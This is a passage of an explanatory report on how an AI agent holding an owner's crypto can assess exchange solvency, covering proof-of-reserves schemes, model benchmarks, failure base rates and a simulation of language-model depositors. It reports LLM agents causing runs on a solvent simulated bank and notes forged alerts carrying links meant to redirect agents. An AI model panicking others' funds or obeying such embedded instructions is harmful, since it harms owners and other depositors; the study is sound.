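Each entry also has a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the data. Any change to the data changes the code, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same code. A customer's code comes from an identifier and a balance. A pair's code comes from the two codes and two balances below it, and the root's code comes from the codes and balances of the two pairs. The exchange publishes the root's code and the total, 100.

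Carol's agent can then check that the total includes her 5 coins:

1. It calculates the code for Carol's own entry.
2. The exchange supplies Dan's code and balance. The agent adds 5 and 60 to get 65 and calculates the pair's code.
3. The exchange supplies the code and total for Alice and Bob. The agent adds 35 and 65 to get 100 and calculates the root's code.
4. It compares both results with the published root.

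Carol needed two entries from the exchange instead of the whole list. The saving grows quickly with the number of users. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, a technical proposal, estimates that a large exchange has about 2²⁸ (268 million) users, and a customer there would need only 28 entries.

Next, the exchange shows that it controls enough coins. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) summarises an early scheme by the bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell, in which the exchange publishes its addresses and signs with the private key of each. Anyone can then add up the balances and compare the total with the one in the root.

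Suppose the exchange has only 95 coins. It could enter Carol's balance as zero and publish a total of 95. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* describes this trick. Only Carol's check would fail, and only if she ran it. If an exchange did this to 1,000 accounts chosen at random and one customer in a thousand ran the check, it would have a 37 percent chance of going undetected. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000. Agents could make this cheating much riskier because they can check every new proof with almost no effort, though the exchange might still pick accounts that nobody has opened for years.

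Carol's agent should also take the root from a public place, such as a blockchain, rather than from her account page. Otherwise the exchange could show different customers different roots, and each customer's check would still pass.

### What zero-knowledge proofs add

Carol's check revealed that another customer has 60 coins. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, discussed this leak in a November 2022 essay that ChainCatcher reposted. He also described an exchange that owes 1,390 ether, has only 890, and hides the gap by inventing a customer with a balance of minus 500. A plain Merkle tree has no subtotals, so it doesn't expose the fake balance. In a sum tree, the customer paired with the fake account would see the negative number and reject the proof, but again only if they check.

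A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An exchange can use one to prove that no balance in its Merkle tree is negative and that the balances add up to the published total, without revealing one customer's data to another. Binance switched from plain Merkle trees to this method in February 2023. *Binance PoS tech assesment* (2023), by the security firm Hacken, lists possible negative balances in fake accounts among the weaknesses the change addressed.

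A scheme called Provisions lets an exchange prove that its assets at least equal its debts without revealing either total. It also covers how two exchanges can show that they are not colluding, for instance by both counting the same coins.

*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes that an exchange can leave accounts out and still produce a mathematically valid proof of solvency, so customers still have to check that their own balances are included. *LPOR* (2026) instead proposes giving up some privacy by having the exchange publish every balance under a code name, so that anyone could add up the total. An agent could do this in seconds.

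### How a correct proof can mislead

An exchange that owes 100 coins and has 70 can borrow 30, publish a proof of full backing and return the coins the next day. With the loan, it held 100 coins but owed 130. An agent can look for large transfers into the exchange's wallets just before the proof and out of them just after, but this won't reveal a loan that stays in place for a month.

An exchange may also own the coins but have pledged them to a lender. The coins stay in the same wallet and the exchange can still sign for them, but the lender gets paid first if the exchange fails. Chainlink's *Exploring Proof of Solvency and Liability Verification Systems*, a page by a company that sells data services to blockchain projects, acknowledges that these proofs cannot rule out such a pledge. The proofs also cannot show that the exchange has no other debts. If an exchange has $100 million, owes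 customers $100 million and owes $50 million to other creditors of equal rank, customers will get about 67 cents on the dollar.

Even an honest proof of reserves becomes less reliable with age, because the exchange can lend or spend the coins an hour later. A five-month-old proof is little evidence of what the exchange holds now.

An accountant's name on a proof-of-reserves report may add less assurance than it seems to. PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), an advisory by staff at the US body that oversees auditors, says that such reports are not audits and give investors no meaningful assurance. In an audit, the accountant examines the company's full financial statements and gives an opinion on them. Many reserve reports instead use "agreed-upon procedures", where management decides what the accountant will check. The accountant reports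 the findings without judging whether the checks were enough.

The accounting firm Mazars paused its proof-of-reserves reports for crypto clients in December 2022, weeks after Binance hired it, because of concerns about how the public understood them. The SEC has warned that some companies use terms such as "GAAP audit" for work that is less than a full audit. An agent can check whether a report includes an auditor's opinion, names the auditing standard and states the platform's debts. Even a full audit doesn't guarantee solvency, since FTX had audited accounts for 2021 and collapsed the next year.

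### A balance sheet that depends on its own token

Suppose an exchange owes its customers $1 billion, and its largest asset is 100 million tokens that it created itself, quoted at $5 each. It has also lent $150 million to a trading firm that its founder owns, and the firm can repay the loan only with $150 million worth of the same token.

| $ million | At the quoted price | After the token falls 80% |
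|---|---|---|
| Cash and major coins | 600 | 600 |
| Loan to the founder's trading firm | 150 | 30 |
| The exchange's own token | 500 | 100 |
| **Total assets** | **1,250** | **730** |
| Owed to customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Surplus or shortfall** | **+250** | **−270** |

The exchange at first appears to have $1.25 for every dollar it owes, but after the fall it has 73 cents. A fall of about 39 percent is enough to wipe out the surplus, and bad news about the exchange could easily cause a fall that large, as it did for FTX's own token.

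An agent could have spotted the problem before the fall by comparing the exchange's holding with the token's daily trading volume. If $5 million of the token trades on a normal day, and the exchange can sell a tenth of that without moving the price, it would need 1,000 trading days to sell its $500 million. The cautious approach is to count both the token and the loan as worthless, which leaves 60 cents of assets for each dollar owed.

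A proof of reserves could accurately show 100 million of an exchange's own tokens in its wallet even if the exchange is short of other coins it owes. An agent should therefore compare assets and debts coin by coin. An exchange that owes 10,000 bitcoin and has 6,000 is 4,000 bitcoin short, however many of its own tokens it has.

### Can language models read the evidence?

An agent can make all these comparisons at any hour, for every platform its owner uses. Researchers have tested how well the underlying language models judge such evidence, though none of the tests described here used an exchange's reserves report.

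*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) planted single numerical errors in copies of the accounts of 43 large American companies. Fourteen complete model runs then checked 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 with errors. Nine of the runs flagged at least 95 percent of the clean accounts as wrong, including seven that flagged all of them. The arithmetic was usually right, but the models treated missing lines as mistakes. For example, GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with the $35 billion of current assets the company reported. The simplified accounts did not list the items that made up the difference.

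The instructions may have encouraged this, since they included a checklist of simple sums. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, made no false accusations. It caught every error at first, but only 79 percent after Panda rounded the planted figures to look like the others. An ordinary program with fixed rules also made no false accusations and caught about half the errors. An agent should probably leave the arithmetic to such a program and use the language model to read the notes.

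Models can miss misleading statements when they read a company's prose. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 cases in which the SEC had acted over false accounts. Given 294 misleading passages from company reports, GPT-5.5 recognised 4 percent as misleading, and the best model recognised 24.5 percent. In another task, with 34 examples, the models also saw the corrected figures, and they almost always judged management's explanation misleading. Every passage and explanation in these two tasks was misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100 percent, and the scores don't measure how often models raise false alarms.

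GPT-5.5 rejected all the clean accounts in one test and accepted nearly all the misleading prose in the other. Its answer may depend more on how someone asks the question than on the company. An agent reading a troubled exchange's announcement has a harder task, because it has the exchange's explanation but no corrected figures.

Models are somewhat better than chance at telling fraudulent annual reports from clean ones. *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 224 Japanese annual reports, 122 of them from fraud cases. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-5 had 0.67. A random forest, an older statistical method, reached 0.75 after training on other reports from the same collection. Some models cited a well-known auditor as a reason to trust the accounts, and they could make the same mistake with a famous name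 on a platform's reserves report.

Older methods also do better than language models at predicting financial distress. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues, 2025) used records from more than 200,000 companies in four Central European countries. It counted a company as distressed if its last accounts showed negative equity, an operating loss and too little ready money to cover short-term debts. For predictions one year ahead, Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.968 for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Four years ahead, the figures were 0.782 and 0.891. In a follow-up, *V4FinBench* (2026), the smaller Llama-3-8B had an AUC of only 0.57 one year ahead, even after extra training on such records, compared with 0.94 for XGBoost.

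The ranking scores don't show a worse problem for an agent that compares a probability with an exit threshold. The probabilities Llama-3.3 gave clustered around a few values, such as 10, 20, 70 and 90 percent. An agent with a threshold of 0.67 percent would leave whenever its model gave 10 percent, and the model might give that figure for nearly every sound company. The agent could instead use the model to extract facts and a separate statistical method to turn them into a probability. Kostrzewa and colleagues note that they did not test the strongest models of the time.

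An agent watching a platform also has to notice what is new. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) tested this skill with 82 news events about semiconductor companies, which professional analysts invented and which were each hidden among real articles and documents. In one, a company changed its profit forecast from "around 20%" to "up to 20%". Agents had to judge whether the information was new, how much it mattered and in which direction. The best agent got all three right in 52.4 percent of cases. Some agents flagged about 1 percent of the surrounding material as important news and others up to about 32 percent, so the choice of model could determine how often an owner gets a pointless message.

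### Could the models have remembered the answers?

A model that read about FTX's collapse in training may appear to predict it from earlier documents when it is actually remembering it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested a model's recall by asking, without showing it any documents, whether Amazon's investment spending rose in the third quarter of 2020. The model gave a 97 percent probability that it did. On 6,619 questions about company results from after its training data ended, the model recalled essentially nothing.

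Memory is unlikely to explain the results on planted errors or invented news, because the researchers created the answers. The SEC cases were public long before the test, and if the models remembered them, their scores should have been higher, so the 4 percent result looks even worse.

The Japanese result is less certain. Sugiura and colleagues found that models could name the company from its financial tables in no more than 5 percent of cases, and that scores did not fall for recent years. However, the best language-model score came from reports that included the text sections, which were not part of the naming test.

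*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that a language model can predict financial trouble rather than recall it. GPT-4o-mini used transcripts of 2,488 calls between company executives and investors to estimate the chance of a credit downgrade within a year. All the calls took place after its training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. A score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between calls) went with a 6.1 percentage point higher chance that S&P downgraded the company. But the study excluded financial companies and covered only companies with credit ratings and public investor calls, and an offshore exchange may have neither.

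### Debts that nobody publishes

An agent can sometimes establish that a platform is in trouble. If the owner had deposited money by the proof's date but the balance is missing from the tree of customer balances, the published total of debts is wrong. If full accounts show debts above the market value of the assets, the platform is insolvent by its own figures. An agent can also reliably notice that a proof is old, that a report leaves out debts, or that a promised report never appeared.

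A proof of reserves cannot show that a platform has no other debts. Suppose that, on the night of the late payout, the exchange's latest proof is three weeks old and gives customers' balances as $1 billion. The owner's $50,000 is in the proof's Merkle tree, and the wallets still contain $980 million in major coins. If the exchange has pledged those coins as collateral for a $300 million loan, the lender gets paid first, leaving 68 cents for each dollar owed to customers. Every check would give the same result with or without the loan.

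A stronger model would read the exchange's public documents better, but it couldn't read a contract that the exchange has kept private, which an auditor or regulator can demand to see. An agent that finds nothing wrong should therefore become only slightly more confident in the exchange, while a failed check can justify withdrawing the user's money immediately.

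## How well warning signs predict failure

An agent that has read everything a platform publishes still has to estimate the platform's chance of failure. It can start from the base rate, the share of similar platforms that fail in a given period, and raise or lower its estimate as signs appear.

### How often exchanges close

*Beware the middleman* (Moore and Christin, 2013) found that 45 percent of bitcoin exchanges founded before January 2013 had shut. Their median lifetime was 381 days, according to CoinDesk's *45 percent of bitcoin exchanges fail study finds*. *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2016) followed 80 exchanges up to March 2015, by which time 38 had closed. The yearly chance of closing peaked at about 40 percent in 2012 and fell to about 15 percent by the end of the study.

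The closure rate later fell further. Mukherjee and Moore, in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, counted 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022, of which 327, or 40 percent, had closed. About three quarters lasted at least three years, which implies a closure rate of roughly 9 percent a year, 0.8 percent a month or 0.2 percent a week. The true rate may be higher, because exchanges that closed within months of opening are the most likely to be missing from the count. There is no central register of exchanges, and the three public lists that the researchers compared ranged from 610 names to 1,768.

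Some exchanges close without customers losing money. Moore, Christin and Szurdi could find out whether customers were repaid in only 16 of the 38 closures they studied. Of those 16 exchanges, five repaid everyone, five repaid part and six repaid nothing. Customers can also lose money at an exchange that stays open. After a theft in August 2016, Bitfinex spread a $68 million loss across all its users.

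An agent can adjust the base rate for the exchange holding its owner's money. In the 2016 study, an exchange's odds of closing in a given quarter were 12 percent lower for each doubling of its trading volume. Mukherjee and Moore found that exchanges that traded only crypto had about 60 percent higher odds of closing than those that also traded ordinary currency. Exchanges open to American customers had 48 percent higher odds. Pressure from regulators may explain the American result, and an exchange that closes under legal pressure may well have the money to repay everyone.

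At these closure rates, if half of all closures cost customers money, coins left idle on a typical exchange for a year face a 4 or 5 percent risk of loss, far above the 0.67 percent exit threshold from the earlier example. Over a single week the risk is about 0.1 percent. An agent with no use for the coins there should probably move them before any warning sign appears. The case for moving them is weaker at a large exchange, since the typical exchange on these lists is small.

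### Weak accounts and bank failures

The record for banks is much longer. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, assembled balance sheets for about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. They measured how close each bank was to insolvency and how much it relied on expensive borrowing instead of ordinary deposits. A bank in the worst 5 percent on both measures had a more than 25 percent chance of failing within three years. Crypto exchanges in general have closed at about the same rate.

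Simple models built on such figures ranked banks well by their risk of failing within a year, with an AUC of 0.86 before deposit insurance and between 0.90 and 0.95 after it, where 0.5 is chance. The economists infer that depositors were slow to react, because if they had withdrawn their money as soon as a bank's accounts looked weak, the bank would have failed sooner and with less warning. Agents that read every filing on the day it appears could shorten the warning by withdrawing that early.

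The record contains few clear cases of a run destroying a sound bank, although Diamond and Dybvig's theory allows for it. Before deposit insurance, the assets of failed banks brought in 52 percent of their book value on average. Runs on weak but solvent banks account for less than 8 percent of those failures if closing a bank destroyed none of its value, and 22 percent if closing destroyed 20 percent of the value. Government examiners of the period blamed runs or a shortage of cash for under 2 percent of the failures they classified. A later review, *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), also concludes that failures almost always follow from poor fundamentals, with or without a run.

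Many bank runs were false alarms. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. The bank survived 2,074 of them. A run raised the chance of failure by 59 percentage points at the weakest tenth of national banks, but by only about 10 points at the strongest tenth. Most failures (8,431 of 10,341) involved no reported run. Newspapers probably missed some runs on small banks, but an agent still can't assume a platform is safe because there hasn't been a run.

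An agent has a good statistical guide to whether an insured or audited bank will fail. It can't use that guide for an exchange that publishes no accounts, so it has to rely more on what customers and managers do.

### Who leaves first

If well-informed customers leave first, their withdrawals are a warning to everyone else. The Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023) used bankruptcy filings to trace withdrawals from five failed platforms.

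| Platform | Dates in 2022 | Share of customer funds withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 9–20 May | 19.9% |
| Celsius | 9–12 June | 9.8% |
| Voyager Digital | 9–20 May | 13.8% |
| Voyager Digital | 12 June–2 July | 38.7% |
| FTX | 6–11 November | 36.7% |
| Genesis | 7–15 November | 20.8% |
| BlockFi | 9–16 November | 12.2% |

Celsius's largest customers withdrew their money fastest. At the peak in June, accounts above $500,000 withdrew about 5 percent of their funds a day, while accounts below $67,000, the slowest group, withdrew about 3 percent. An owner with $50,000 would have been in that slowest group. Accounts above $1 million made 35 percent of all withdrawals.

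The big customers may have known something, but they also had the most to lose, and the filings cover only platforms that failed. In *Understanding Bank Runs*, Iyer and Puri (2012) studied a run on a sound bank. In March 2001, a large cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat failed after a fraud, and customers ran on a smaller bank in the same city that had almost no money at stake in the failed one. In three days, about 3 percent of customers with ordinary accounts withdrew most of their balance. By the paper's counts, about 35 percent of customers above the deposit-insurance limit did so, compared with 2.5 percent of those below it. Customers were less likely to run if they had older accounts or if their household had borrowed from the bank.

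Large and uninsured customers therefore rush to withdraw from sound platforms too, and an agent that copies them will often leave unnecessarily. Insiders' withdrawals are a better clue. *A Tale of Two Runs* (Iyer, Puri and Ryan, 2016) compares two runs on the same bank. Bank staff were less likely than other depositors to run when the risk of insolvency was low, and more likely when it was high. But an agent will rarely see staff withdrawals in time. The public learned of the Celsius chief executive's withdrawals only after the platform had collapsed.

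Trouble at another platform can also make customers run. In the newspaper study, runs that coincided with a run on another bank in the same city were 14 percentage points less likely to end in failure, probably because nervous depositors were running on healthy banks. Customers of the crypto platform Voyager had better reason to worry in 2022, because Voyager and Celsius had both lent money without collateral to Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that failed that summer. Voyager's heaviest withdrawals began the day Celsius froze customer accounts, and Voyager filed for bankruptcy within a month. When one platform fails, an agent should check whether the owner's platform lent to the same borrowers.

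### Six signs and their rival explanations

Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation and a guilty one. The last column gives an observation that would help an agent tell which is correct.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin trading suspended | Violent price moves or a faulty price feed | No money left to lend | Have rivals suspended it too? Can a customer repay a loan and withdraw the freed collateral? |
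| Late payouts | A software fault or a compliance check | Too little cash or too few coins | Does the payout wallet hold enough of the coin while requests wait? |
| Prices out of line with other exchanges | An interruption stops traders from moving money in or out | Customers accept a bad price to escape | Does the gap last after transfers resume? |
| Unusually high yield | Strong demand for loans, or a marketing budget | Reckless lending, or paying old customers with new deposits | Who borrows the money, and against what collateral? |
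| Executives leave | A better job or a quarrel over strategy | They know of a shortfall | Did the heads of finance and compliance go, and did promised accounts still appear? |
| Public reassurance | It is true | It is false | Does it contain anything costly or checkable? |

There is hardly any statistical evidence on whether suspending margin trading, which began the trouble in the opening example, predicts failure. Mukherjee and Moore expected exchanges that offer margin trading to close more often, but they had data on it for only 198 of their 822 exchanges and left it out of their models. Testing that hypothesis would still not have shown whether suspending margin trading predicts closure.

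Late payouts are easier to investigate when the platform pays in cryptocurrency. If its payout wallet is full but no payouts are leaving, a software fault is more likely. If the wallet empties and refills within hours, the platform may just be waiting for staff to transfer funds from offline storage. A wallet that stays empty is a serious warning sign, as it was at AscendEX. Judging by historical American banks, a complete halt is a worse sign than a delay. Of 13,772 episodes in which a bank closed its doors, 10,341 (75 percent) ended in failure. The risk implied by a closure alone was somewhat lower, because in some of those cases the authorities were already shutting the bank permanently.

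Price gaps between exchanges can come from ordinary breakdowns. Morin and Moore, in *How Cryptocurrency Exchange Interruptions Create Arbitrage Opportunities*, examined 41 interruptions at Bitfinex and found that fewer traders were moving larger amounts of bitcoin during them. Arbitrage, which is buying a coin where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, normally closes such gaps. If a gap persists when deposits and withdrawals both appear to work, traders are passing up a profit. They may doubt that the exchange will pay them, so the gap deserves much more weight as a warning sign.

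In August 2021, all five platforms in the Chicago Fed's study offered between 7.4 and 9 percent on stablecoins, when most bank accounts paid effectively nothing. A customer who left Celsius then would have given up about ten months of interest before it froze withdrawals, or roughly $3,700 on $50,000 at its rate of 8.88 percent. If the customer had stayed and let the interest build up, it would have been frozen along with the deposit. An agent should treat a high yield as a reason to assume a higher base rate of failure and to keep less money on the platform from the start.

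Neither the exchange studies nor the bank studies counted executive departures, so an agent can only guess how much weight to give them. Departures may also come too late to help, as they did at BitMart.

Reassurance predicted survival slightly better in the bank runs covered by old newspapers than it has in crypto. Banks that survived a run were more likely than banks that failed to have sent a public signal of strength, such as a conspicuous delivery of gold or cash. But newspapers reported injections of new capital about as often at banks that failed as at banks that survived. A rescuer can misjudge the size of the shortfall, so visible new money calls for caution, even though it looked like the best sign at Binance and Bybit.

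An agent can identify some false reassurances by checking them. Voyager wrote on Twitter that "USD held with Voyager is FDIC insured up to $250K". Regulators said the company had misrepresented how deposit insurance applied to its customers. By checking the insurance rules, an agent could have found that the insurance did not protect customers against Voyager's own failure. A false claim about customers' protection should count heavily against a platform.

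### Working out the new probability

Suppose an exchange has a 1 percent chance of failing in the next month, slightly more than the average closure rate, and then suspends margin trading. Assume that 50 percent of failing exchanges and 5 percent of sound ones suspend margin trading in a given month, so the sign is ten times as likely at a failing exchange. These figures are assumptions, not measurements.

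| Out of 10,000 exchanges | Fail | Survive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 |
| Those that suspend margin trading | 50 | 495 |

The owner's exchange is now one of the 545 in the bottom row, and 50 of those fail, so its chance of failing is 50 / 545, or about 9 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly using odds. The exchange's odds of failing started at 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is ten here, gives 10 to 99, a probability of 10 / 109, or again about 9 percent.

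A ratio of 3 would have given a failure probability of about 3 percent, and a ratio of 30 about 23 percent. An owner who can leave for a small fee would do so at either ratio, since even the original 1 percent was above the 0.67 percent threshold. An owner whose threshold is 8.3 percent would stay at a ratio of 3 but leave at a ratio of 30.

The closest measured ratio for exchanges is for breaches, which Moore, Christin and Szurdi define as losses of customers' funds through the operators' negligence or misconduct. A breach occurred in 10 of the 38 quarters in which an exchange closed (26 percent) and in 17 of the 509 other quarters (3 percent), a ratio of about 8. That ratio raises a 1 percent starting risk to 7.4 percent, so the owner with the 8.3 percent threshold should stay. A breach is far more serious than a suspended service, so a ratio of ten may be much too high for the margin notice.

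Even the measured ratio is uncertain, because Mukherjee and Moore found only a weak link between breaches and closure in their larger sample, and no link between breaches and how long an exchange lasted. Outsiders may also learn of a breach too late. Bitcoin-24.com suffered one in October 2012 that did not become public until March 2013.

A bank run was a much stronger sign of failure. Based on the newspaper study's annual rates for national banks, a run was nearly 100 times as likely at a bank that failed as at one that survived. But only 0.89 percent of banks failed each year, so slightly more than half of runs did not end in failure.

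Now suppose payouts are late too, and late payouts are also ten times as likely at failing exchanges as at sound ones. Multiplying the odds by ten again gives 100 to 99, or about a 50 percent chance of failure. This is correct only if, among exchanges that have already suspended margin trading, late payouts are still ten times as likely at the failing ones. They may not be, because a single computer outage could cause both signs at a sound exchange.

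Suppose that 80 percent of the exchanges in the bottom row that fail also pay late, as do 60 percent of those that survive. Of the exchanges that pay late, 40 then fail and 297 survive, so the chance of failure is about 12 percent. The borrowed position in the opening example had an exit threshold of 25 percent, so an agent that counted the outage once would keep the position. If it counted the outage twice, it would close the position at a loss. An agent could make the same mistake with news reports, because fifty articles that repeat one investigator's post are a single sign.

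Good news also changes the estimate, though often not by much. If 99 percent of sound exchanges and 80 percent of failing ones would still pay a small test withdrawal, a successful test lowers the estimated chance of failure from 9 percent to about 7.5 percent.

### Forged signs

All of this assumes the sign is real. The newspaper study found 53 runs on national banks that began with false information or confusion. Newspapers once confused the First National Bank of Minneapolis with the First National Bank of Memphis and reported that the Minneapolis bank had suspended payments. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and other people mistook the crowd for a bank run and started one.

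Such runs raised the chance of failure by 11 percentage points, compared with 40 points for other runs. Among the strongest third of banks, they did not raise it. But a false rumour can still start a run on an insolvent bank. In January 1924, one set off a heavy run on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico. The run exposed the bank's bad loans, and depositors recovered only 29 percent. An agent that disproves a rumour has removed one reason to leave, but it hasn't shown that the platform is sound.

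Forgers can exploit a low exit threshold. Suppose an agent sees a notice that its exchange is about to freeze withdrawals, and thinks it is 95 percent likely to be fake. If a genuine notice would mean a 50 percent chance of failure, the risk is still at least 2.5 percent, almost four times the 0.67 percent threshold. The agent should withdraw, and so should every other agent in the same position. Someone who has bet against the exchange's own token could therefore profit from a forged notice even if hardly anybody believes it.

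If the agent checks the exchange's own website, its data connection and its recent payouts, and lowers its estimate of the chance that the notice is genuine to 1 percent, the added risk falls to 0.5 percent. A notice from an official account can still be false. In January 2024 an intruder took over the SEC's account on X and announced an approval of bitcoin funds that the agency had not yet given.

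Forged messages are most dangerous after a real incident, because the alarming part is true. In August 2023 a thief took over the phone number of an employee at Kroll, which handled customers' claims in the FTX, BlockFi and Genesis bankruptcies. The thief obtained claimants' details, and FTX customers then received emails saying they could begin withdrawing their assets. After a freeze or theft, an agent should expect similar messages with a link to a "recovery" page, a new address for the coins or a request for the private key.

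The agent should check the news separately from any instructions that come with it. It can take a report of a theft seriously and still ignore every link, address and phone number in the report. If it decides to withdraw, it should use its existing connection to the exchange and send the money to a destination the owner approved before the trouble began.

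## Experiments with AI agents under financial stress

An agent may estimate a platform's chance of failure well and still decide badly, withdrawing over a tiny risk or staying despite a large one. It may also react to other agents that are reacting to it. To see how language models behave in these situations, researchers have given them deposits, fund shares and trading accounts in simulated markets.

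### Fifteen depositors at one bank

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) introduces a simulation called FRAIL. In its bank-run game, 15 copies of the same language model each have about $1 in the same bank. The bank has $1.125 in cash and $15.075 in long-term assets, which pay $1.131 per dollar if the bank holds them to the end but $0.85 if it sells them early. A depositor who stays to the end gets $1.114, and one who withdraws early gets $1.00.

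The game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, every depositor either withdraws everything or stays. The depositors know the bank's cash, its assets and the share of deposits withdrawn as of the previous round, but they cannot talk to one another. The bank pays from cash first and then by selling assets. It fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal, or if its remaining assets, valued at what they will eventually pay, no longer cover what it owes. If nobody withdraws, the bank ends up with $18.18 and owes $16.71. It becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass $8.48, or about 57 percent of deposits.

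When depositors had no way to coordinate, 27 of 35 banks (77 percent) failed. The researchers then tried three ways for depositors to commit to staying. The bank could pay for the commitment, the bank could ask for it without paying, or the depositors could form their own coalition. With coalitions, 9 of 35 banks (26 percent) failed. The table shows how many of five banks survived for each model.

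| Model | No coordination | Paid commitments | Unpaid commitments | Depositor coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **All, out of 35** | **8** | **19** | **25** | **26** |

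Five episodes per model are too few to rank the models precisely. The true survival rate could be as high as 43 percent for the four models whose banks never survived, and as low as 57 percent for DeepSeek, whose bank always did. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between DeepSeek and those four models is probably real.

DeepSeek was less steady in a second game, in which eight lenders decide in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. Overall, the borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 episodes, 26 times before its first assets matured. DeepSeek's borrowers defaulted in all five of their episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5's survived three out of five. An owner therefore can't assume that a model that stayed calm in the bank-run game will stay calm elsewhere.

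A third game replaced the depositors with backers of a crowdfunding project that would refund them if it failed to raise enough. Of 35 projects, 27 went ahead. A backer who waits does no lasting damage to the others, whereas each withdrawal from the bank forces a sale at 85 cents and leaves less for everyone who remains.

### Was the bank sound?

The bank could pay everyone if everyone waited, but depositors had reason to be nervous because its assets would not cover its deposits if sold early. At early-sale prices the assets came to $13.94 against $15 of deposits, or 93 cents on the dollar. The bank's proportions match those that *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* calculated from Silicon Valley Bank's accounts. FRAIL counts the bank as solvent because it values the assets at maturity, much as Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet carried bonds above their market price.

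Leaving was also often the right choice for the individual depositor. A depositor who is still in the bank when it just becomes insolvent gets about 84 cents on the dollar. Leaving early gives up 11.4 cents of interest, while a failure costs a depositor who stays about 28 cents, so leaving is better when the chance of failure is above about 41 percent. A depositor among copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose bank failed every time, should have left at once, while one among copies of DeepSeek should have stayed, even though the bank and its accounts were the same. Knowing which model managed the other accounts would have helped a depositor more than studying the balance sheet again.

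Even when the researchers reran four of the models with banks that had more cash and better returns, only 3 of 20 survived without coordination.

### What a 5 percent report does

Each depositor in FRAIL reports a probability of leaving, from 0 to 100 percent, instead of choosing whether to leave. The simulation then uses that probability to decide at random whether the depositor leaves. Those who stay go through the same process in the next round. A depositor who reports 5 percent every round has a 46 percent chance of leaving within 12 rounds (1 − 0.95¹²).

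This has a large effect on the bank. If all 15 depositors report 5 percent in every round and ignore one another, the bank still fails in about one episode in five. If they all report 10 percent, it fails in about nine out of ten. A steady 8.5 percent from everyone would reproduce the 77 percent failure rate without any panic.

A model that reports a 5 percent chance of withdrawing may simply be fairly sure about staying. In one episode with unpaid commitments, a Claude Sonnet 5 depositor reported 5 percent, citing the commitments and the absence of withdrawals as evidence that the bank was stable. It would presumably have stayed if the researchers had asked for a plain decision. Depositors also could not allow for the repeated draws, because their instructions did not give the number of rounds.

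The random draws can't explain the whole result, because DeepSeek's depositors faced the same procedure and their bank never failed. Without coordination, the average report rose toward 53 percent as the rounds went on, so most models were reacting to what they saw. A few withdrawals probably happened by chance in the early rounds, and the remaining depositors took them as bad news. The instructions encouraged this by reminding depositors that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk".

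An experiment with plain yes-or-no decisions would separate the two effects. Fu and colleagues list one as a possible check on their results but have not reported it. Until someone does this experiment, the 77 percent figure is good evidence that language models can run on a bank that could have paid them, but it is not a reliable measure of how often they would.

The instructions also asked each model to simulate "a single depositor". A model might imitate the frightened depositors it has read about, and behave differently when managing an owner's real account.

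### Why coalitions helped

The simulation blocked withdrawals by depositors who had joined the coalition and required three rounds' notice to leave it. Once members have locked in about $6.52 in total, the other depositors don't have enough money to make the bank insolvent by withdrawing. Coalitions locked in an average of $6.35 in the first round and $11.90 in all.

Much of the improvement was therefore mechanical, but it also depended on the models' willingness to join, which varied a great deal. Coalitions saved every bank whose depositors were Claude Sonnet 5, but only one of ten with the two GPT models. Members could see how much the coalition had committed and vote to announce the total to outsiders. Depositors who didn't join put their chance of leaving at around 20 percent, far below the level without coordination, so the locked money seems to have reassured them too.

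Paying depositors to stay worked less well than asking them to. Because the promised bonuses added to its debts, the bank offered them sparingly, and fewer depositors committed early.

Customers of a troubled exchange should be careful about copying this, because in FRAIL the bank's accounts are always accurate and depositors know it. A coalition can stop a run on a platform that is solvent but illiquid, but if the platform is insolvent, the coalition only changes who bears the loss. An agent that locked up its owner's coins at FTX in November 2022 to reassure other customers would have helped hide an $8 billion shortfall.

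### Learning from rare losses

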